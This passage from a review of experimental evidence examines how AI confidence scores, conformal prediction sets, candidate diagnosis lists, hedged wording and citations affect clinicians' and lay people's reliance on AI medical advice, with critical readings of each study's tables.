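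Physicians also saw the two cues together, so the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination could have produced the gain. Even a meaningless coloured light might have made physicians read more carefully. Separating these explanations would take a trial with more groups, such as one that saw only the benchmark figure and another that saw a light with random colours.

Planted errors are probably easier for the rating models to detect than natural ones. The researchers planted errors that GPT-5.1, one of the raters, might never have made itself. When ChatGPT's advice contains a natural error, GPT-5.1 is judging its own mistake, and models from other companies often share such mistakes. A light based on their ratings could then be orange or green when the advice is wrong and the doctor needs a warning.

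The share of wrong advice affects how believable a red light is, too. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, 90% of red lights are justified. When only 5% are wrong, the share is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = 0.32$$

so about two out of three red lights would be false alarms. Physicians who saw this every day might start to ignore them, which a single 75-minute session can't reveal.

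### Pharmacists checking pills

A trial with pharmacists better isolates the effect of displaying certainty, although the AI was again an image classifier. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accept or reject each one. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. A random half received the advice as check marks for features such as colour and shape. The others also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities the network generated for the image.

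The researchers selected the images so that the advice was wrong 21% of the time, far above the model's usual error rate of about 1.5%. The table gives the share of correct decisions. Decisions made without AI can't be split by advice, so the table shows the same figure twice for each kind of bottle.

| Bottle | Advice | No AI | AI without certainty | AI with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill | Reject (right) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
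| Right pill | Accept (right) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pill | Accept (wrong) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill | Reject (wrong) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the certainty display were better at resisting both kinds of wrong advice than those who didn't, but they accepted fewer correctly filled bottles when the AI recommended accepting them. Overall, they made slightly more mistakes. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, accuracy rose while resistance fell.

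The extra mistakes were mostly harmless. Based on the number of bottles of each kind, the 15 pharmacists with the certainty display let about 18 wrong pills through, compared with about 34 in the other group. They also rejected about 86 correctly filled bottles, compared with 52. A pharmacy would probably accept 34 unnecessary checks to prevent 16 patients from getting the wrong medicine.

The most important comparison rests on very little data. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles in which the AI recommended accepting a wrong pill, so 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. A difference of two decisions is no evidence that the display protects against this kind of error. The fall in acceptance of correct bottles has much stronger support because it comes from 900 decisions per group. With 15 pharmacists per group, a few unusually cautious people could still have influenced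 any of these figures. The pharmacists also saw the advice before deciding, so their results are not strictly adoption and resistance rates.

### Low confidence in breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the diagnosis from an AI image classifier that was 81% accurate, and later also saw its probabilities and the suspected location of the tumour. The researchers counted a probability of 90% or more as high confidence.

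When the AI's confidence was low, clinicians reported trust 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no probabilities. Their agreement with the advice was also 0.19 points lower, and they took longer to decide. High confidence didn't significantly change any of these measures. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

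The paper also concludes that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy. The evidence for this is weak because the figures look wrong. It reports a fall of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence as statistically significant, but a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence as far from significant, which is hard to explain without a misprint or a mistake in the analysis.

Every clinician saw the advice without probabilities first, so practice, fatigue or experience of the AI's mistakes could also explain some of the changes. Images on which the AI has low confidence may be difficult for people too, so clinicians might have taken longer and agreed less on those images even with the probability hidden. Since the results aren't split by right and wrong advice, they don't show whether the extra caution was useful.

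### Accuracy on similar past cases

A system can show how often it has been right on similar cases instead of a confidence score. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues recommend this to designers of clinical systems in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). They cite a study of 272 participants in which showing an AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

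In the original study, *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults, not clinicians, through the website Prolific and gave them a non-medical task, predicting whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions. The AI was wrong on eight, which the researchers chose so that its confidence was misleadingly high on four and suitably low on the other four. In the table, "similar people" means those whom a second, simpler model had put in the same group.

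The last three columns give the odds of following the AI's prediction, relative to participants who saw the prediction alone.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds, AI right | Odds, AI wrong with high confidence | Odds, AI wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
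| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Only the groups in the last two rows did significantly better than the group without AI. The ordinary confidence score did about as well as accuracy on similar people, so the study gives no reason to replace one with the other. The abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores* leaves this out. Participants who had information about similar cases followed the AI's confident errors more often than those who saw the prediction alone. They followed them somewhat less often than participants with a confidence score, but chance could explain that difference. The abstract nevertheless describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

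Both displays made people follow the AI when the number was high and doubt it when the number was low, whether or not the number was reliable. Across all the AI's errors, these effects roughly cancelled out because the researchers had assigned high confidence to half of them. The net effect could be much worse with a real language model. On the MetaMedQA exam questions, about three-quarters of GPT-6 Sol's errors had a stated confidence of at least 90%. If doctors reacted as these participants did, displaying that confidence would increase overreliance on most of the errors.

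Overall accuracy had only a weak effect on members of the public guessing incomes. If physicians respond in the same way, the benchmark figure probably contributed little to the 7.6-point gain in the traffic-light trial. That is only a guess, since trained physicians reading a case may react differently.

### Why are the effects often small?

One reason is that a confidence score can improve the final answer only where the clinician and the AI disagree and one of them is right. In the study of 46 physicians, wrong advice changed only 17 of the 736 answers from right to wrong, so resisting all of it would have raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. A display could prevent half of those changes and still show almost no effect on average accuracy.

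Some clinicians also rarely revise their answers after seeing AI advice. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answers. Although they knew the AI was 80% accurate, they adopted correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They resisted incorrect advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, while copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

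The high resistance rate is misleading on its own, because people who ignore all advice would score 100%. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, but early-career and established dermatologists gained about equally little from it. The scoring may somewhat exaggerate participants' reluctance to change their answers, because they answered on a scale from 0 to 100 and anything between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. Someone who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion therefore got no credit.

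The AI's advice also appeared as a position on the scale, but the researchers placed it at random between 15 and 25 points from one end, so its apparent confidence couldn't have helped the dermatologists tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The study therefore shows how reluctant these dermatologists were to switch, but not how they would respond to an informative score.

Other clinicians follow AI suggestions too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions on the first ten mammograms had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. A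 single display may not work well both for these radiologists, who needed a warning about errors, and for the dermatologists, who needed a reason to reconsider their own answers.

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice might explain some of the dermatologists' reluctance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a non-medical study, people who had already made a judgment were sceptical of advice that contradicted it. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. But the 46 physicians in the study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues also answered first, and they adopted correct advice 64% of the time. They saw a written answer with sources, whereas the dermatologists saw only a mark on a scale, so being able to check the advice may matter more than whether they answered first.

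Doctors also have good reason to discount a confidence score when they disagree with the AI. Calibration is measured across all of a system's answers, including the many that the doctor agrees with, and disagreement is evidence that the AI may be wrong. In the dermatologists' study, the AI was right on 79% of all images, but when either the AI or the dermatologist was right, but not both, it was the AI 71% of the time. A doctor who sees "79%" beside a diagnosis that contradicts her own should therefore put its chance of being right somewhat below 79%, though 71% would still have justified switching far more often than the dermatologists did.

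AI advice sometimes helps clinicians little, so a confidence score has less to improve. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

People need experience to learn how much to trust a confidence score. The participants in the income study had ten practice rounds and found out after every decision whether they had been right. The dermatologists found out how accurate the advice had been only after the last image. In a clinic, the doctor who made the decision may not learn the true diagnosis for weeks, or ever. A hospital that introduces confidence scores could let its doctors practise on past cases with known outcomes, including some where the AI was confident and wrong.

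## Do candidate lists, hedged wording or citations guide people better than a score?

A system can express doubt without a percentage. It can offer several possible diagnoses, begin its answer with "I'm not sure, but", or link to its sources so that the doctor can check them. Researchers have tested all three on people, but clinicians took part in only two of the six main experiments. Only two others, both with members of the public, included an ordinary confidence score for comparison.

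### Conformal sets shown to lay people

A conformal set gets longer when the model is less certain. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from this signal. They recruited 450 lay people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some participants had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so both contained the right answer about equally often.

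People did better with conformal sets than with three-item lists on all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, their accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and they helped most when they contained only one option. People may have gained from having fewer options to consider, from learning how certain the model was, or both.

The study doesn't show that a set works better than a score, because no group saw the model's top answer with its confidence score. That answer alone was right on 67% of the comments, so people who had the model's help still did worse than the model.

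The wording on the screen could also mislead. Participants judging comments read that there was "a 92% probability the answer is one of" the options, regardless of how many options the set contained, but 92% was only the average coverage. They chose an answer from the set 92% of the time, so they may have taken the figure at face value.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with predictions that included a score in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 lay people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no AI help. The others saw the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set in order of likelihood but without probabilities. Twelve of each person's images were distorted with effects such as blur, snow and frost.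 The researchers counted an image as hard if the model gave the right label a low probability.

The table shows the share of correct answers for four kinds of image.

| Images | Average set size | No AI | Top label with probability | Ten labels with probabilities | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, undistorted, shorter sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
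| Hard, distorted, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, longer sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy distorted images, the model's top label was always right, so extra options could only distract people. On the hard ones, the top label was almost always wrong and the sets did better, partly because they contained the right label more often. In the third row, they included it for 90% of the images, compared with 60% for the ten-label lists. People did no better with sets averaging 91 options than with no AI.

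People were most accurate overall with the sets (66%, against 63% with the top label and its probability), but half of the images were hard by design. On the distorted images, people would be more accurate with the sets only if more than about a third were hard. If a tenth were hard, they would get about 84% right with the top label and 76% with the sets. This favours showing one answer and its probability when confidence is high, and a set otherwise.

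The sets covered distorted images well partly by luck, since these images were not exchangeable with the undistorted ones used for calibration. Coverage held up because the sets grew much longer, whereas the single-answer sets in the kidney disease study did not grow.

### What a set leaves out

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is still unclear how useful these sets are for human decisions, because a coverage guarantee has no simple relationship to what the person is trying to achieve. For example, suppose a set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 17%. One patient has a 50% chance of chlamydia and a 45% chance of syphilis, and for another the chances are 80% and 18%. Both patients get the same set. A doctor who treats for syphilis when its probability is above 30% should treat only the first patient for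 it, but can't tell from the sets which patient that is. Showing the probabilities beside the options would solve this, provided they were calibrated.

Sets can also contain options an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave those images. The sets reliably included the true class, but they often added unlikely ones. A pathologist might waste time ruling these out, or stop taking the sets seriously.

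No one seems to have published an experiment in which clinicians made decisions with conformal sets. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) calls for future randomized trials comparing radiologists' accuracy and speed with and without the system.

### Five diagnoses for radiologists

The closest evidence from clinicians is about a simpler kind of list. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans and asked them to type a diagnosis for each. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

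| | One diagnosis | Five diagnoses | One diagnosis with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first or only diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The results are given as ranges because they varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning clearly did better than the radiologists who worked alone.

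The last row is worrying because when the first item on the five-item list was wrong, radiologists who had the list still gave that item as their diagnosis in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. That could explain why the radiologists chose something from the list, but it explains less well why they chose the first item.

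The accuracy of the advice also differed between the groups, which makes the formats hard to compare. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 13 of the 20 cases when it wrote a list and in 16 when it wrote out its reasoning. This 15-percentage-point difference is larger than the 9.7-point gap in accuracy between the two groups of radiologists, so better advice could explain much of that gap.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. A regression controlling for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the list group scored 95.8% and the reasoning group 94.0%. With scores this high, nearly all of these cases must have involved correct advice, so they provide little evidence about how well people resist wrong advice.

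GPT-4 also made its mistakes on different cases in each group. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more tempting, and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without GPT-4. The evidence that lists encourage overreliance is therefore only suggestive. A trial that put the same wrong diagnosis into all three formats would be a better test.

Unlike a conformal set, GPT-4's list always had five items, so its length did not show how uncertain the model was. It also had no coverage target. The researchers found afterwards that it contained the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. With a conformal set, a hospital chooses the average coverage in advance, and an easy case might get a single diagnosis where GPT-4 would still list five.

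A coverage guarantee doesn't help a doctor who habitually picks the diagnosis at the top. Cresswell and colleagues avoided this problem by not showing participants how the model had ranked the options. A hospital could likewise list diagnoses alphabetically, but this would withhold useful information about the model's ranking.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Hedged wording needs no extra space on the screen, and people use it in ordinary conversation. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 404 lay people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In two of these three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers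 placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Participants without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

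An exploratory analysis shows how the hedges worked. The figures are the share of participants' own answers that were correct.

| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. First-person hedges seem to have worked partly by making people warier of the whole system. People who saw them did better even on wrong answers without a hedge (43.6%, against 33.0% for people who never saw hedges) and were less willing to use the system in future. Impersonal hedges had more effect on the particular answers they were attached to.

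As in the traffic-light trial, a high share of the advice was wrong, which favours anything that makes people more doubtful. The next table shows estimated results if only 10% of the advice were wrong and people reacted to each kind of answer as they did in the experiment.

| Answers with a hedge | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| All | 85.5% | 79.6% |
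| Only the wrong ones | 88.2% | 90.1% |

Rough estimates from eight questions suggest that hedging every answer would do more harm than good, and that even perfectly placed hedges would raise accuracy by only one or two points. A standard disclaimer on every answer therefore seems a poor substitute for a signal of which answers are likely to be wrong.

Hedges encouraged some people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The extra searching may be more useful than the change in agreement, since a search can show whether the doubt was justified. But some participants thought the system was hedging to avoid liability or to seem more human, so people don't always take a hedge as a reason to check.

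### One score, or a score for every step or word

A single hedge or score covers the whole answer, even if the model is sure of the diagnosis and unsure of the dose. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 lay people eight medical questions of the kind that Kim and colleagues used, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. All four groups saw the same answers, but three also saw one of the following:

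- A single confidence figure for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- A diagram of the argument, with a figure for the main claim and for each point for or against it.
- Red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement, AI right | Agreement, AI wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
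| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, apparently whether the AI was right or wrong. This may be because a low word probability often reflects a choice between synonyms, while a confidently stated false claim stays unshaded and looks safe.

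Participants who saw a score for each step checked less than those who saw no uncertainty information. They clicked a link on 32% of the questions, compared with 56%, and made fewer searches. The paper gives inconsistent figures for link clicks, so the size of this difference is uncertain. One participant who saw the scores felt no need to verify because the AI seemed to have summarized all the important information. Seeing the model's doubts in detail can evidently make people feel that someone has already checked the answer.

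The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in design and in how uncertainty was measured. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the models' usual overconfidence, so a better score might have helped more. Their results do show that adding detail to a poor signal is unlikely to make it useful.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation gives a doctor something to check. In the study of 46 physicians by Chanda and colleagues, each of the assistant's answers came with up to five passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. The physicians had to judge whether each passage supported the assistant's answer before deciding whether to change their own. The table gives their adoption and resistance rates by that judgment.

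| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supported the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when they saw no support for wrong advice, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the advice. These figures come from only 48 decisions, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

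The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the table doesn't prove that citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians judged each passage after seeing the assistant's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously. Physicians who were unsure of the topic may also have been more easily persuaded by both the answer and the passage. No group saw answers without citations, and the physicians might have accepted just as many wrong answers, or more, without them.

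Perceived support was still a useful sign of whether the assistant was right. Three physicians judged the citations for 192 questions, and an answer counted as supported if at least two found a supportive passage. The assistant was right on 92.9% of the supported answers and 65.8% of the others. These rates imply that reviewing only the 38 unsupported answers would find 13 of the 24 errors. As a confidence score, this yes-or-no judgment would have an AUROC of about 0.70, the same as GPT-4o's stated confidence on MedQA in 2024, though on different questions. It also takes physicians' time, while getting a stated confidence takes almost no extra resources.

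The other 11 errors are the dangerous ones, because most of the physicians who read their citations thought they supported the answers. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would make the answer correct. For example, a guideline may confirm that a drug treats rosacea but not that it is the best choice for this patient.

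Ordinary users may not read the sources as carefully as the physicians did, or at all. The physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, lay participants said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant said a link's title was enough if it seemed to agree with the AI. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations raised non-experts' trust in an answer even when the citations were random.

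Chanda and colleagues propose testing how citations affect physicians' decisions by showing physicians right and wrong answers with supporting passages, contradicting passages, passages that only match the topic, or no passages. They also suggest designs that tell the physician whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that small models can judge fairly well whether a document supports a claim on non-medical questions, so a hospital could generate such labels cheaply. A wrong label would be risky, because a physician who saw a passage marked as proof might no longer read it.
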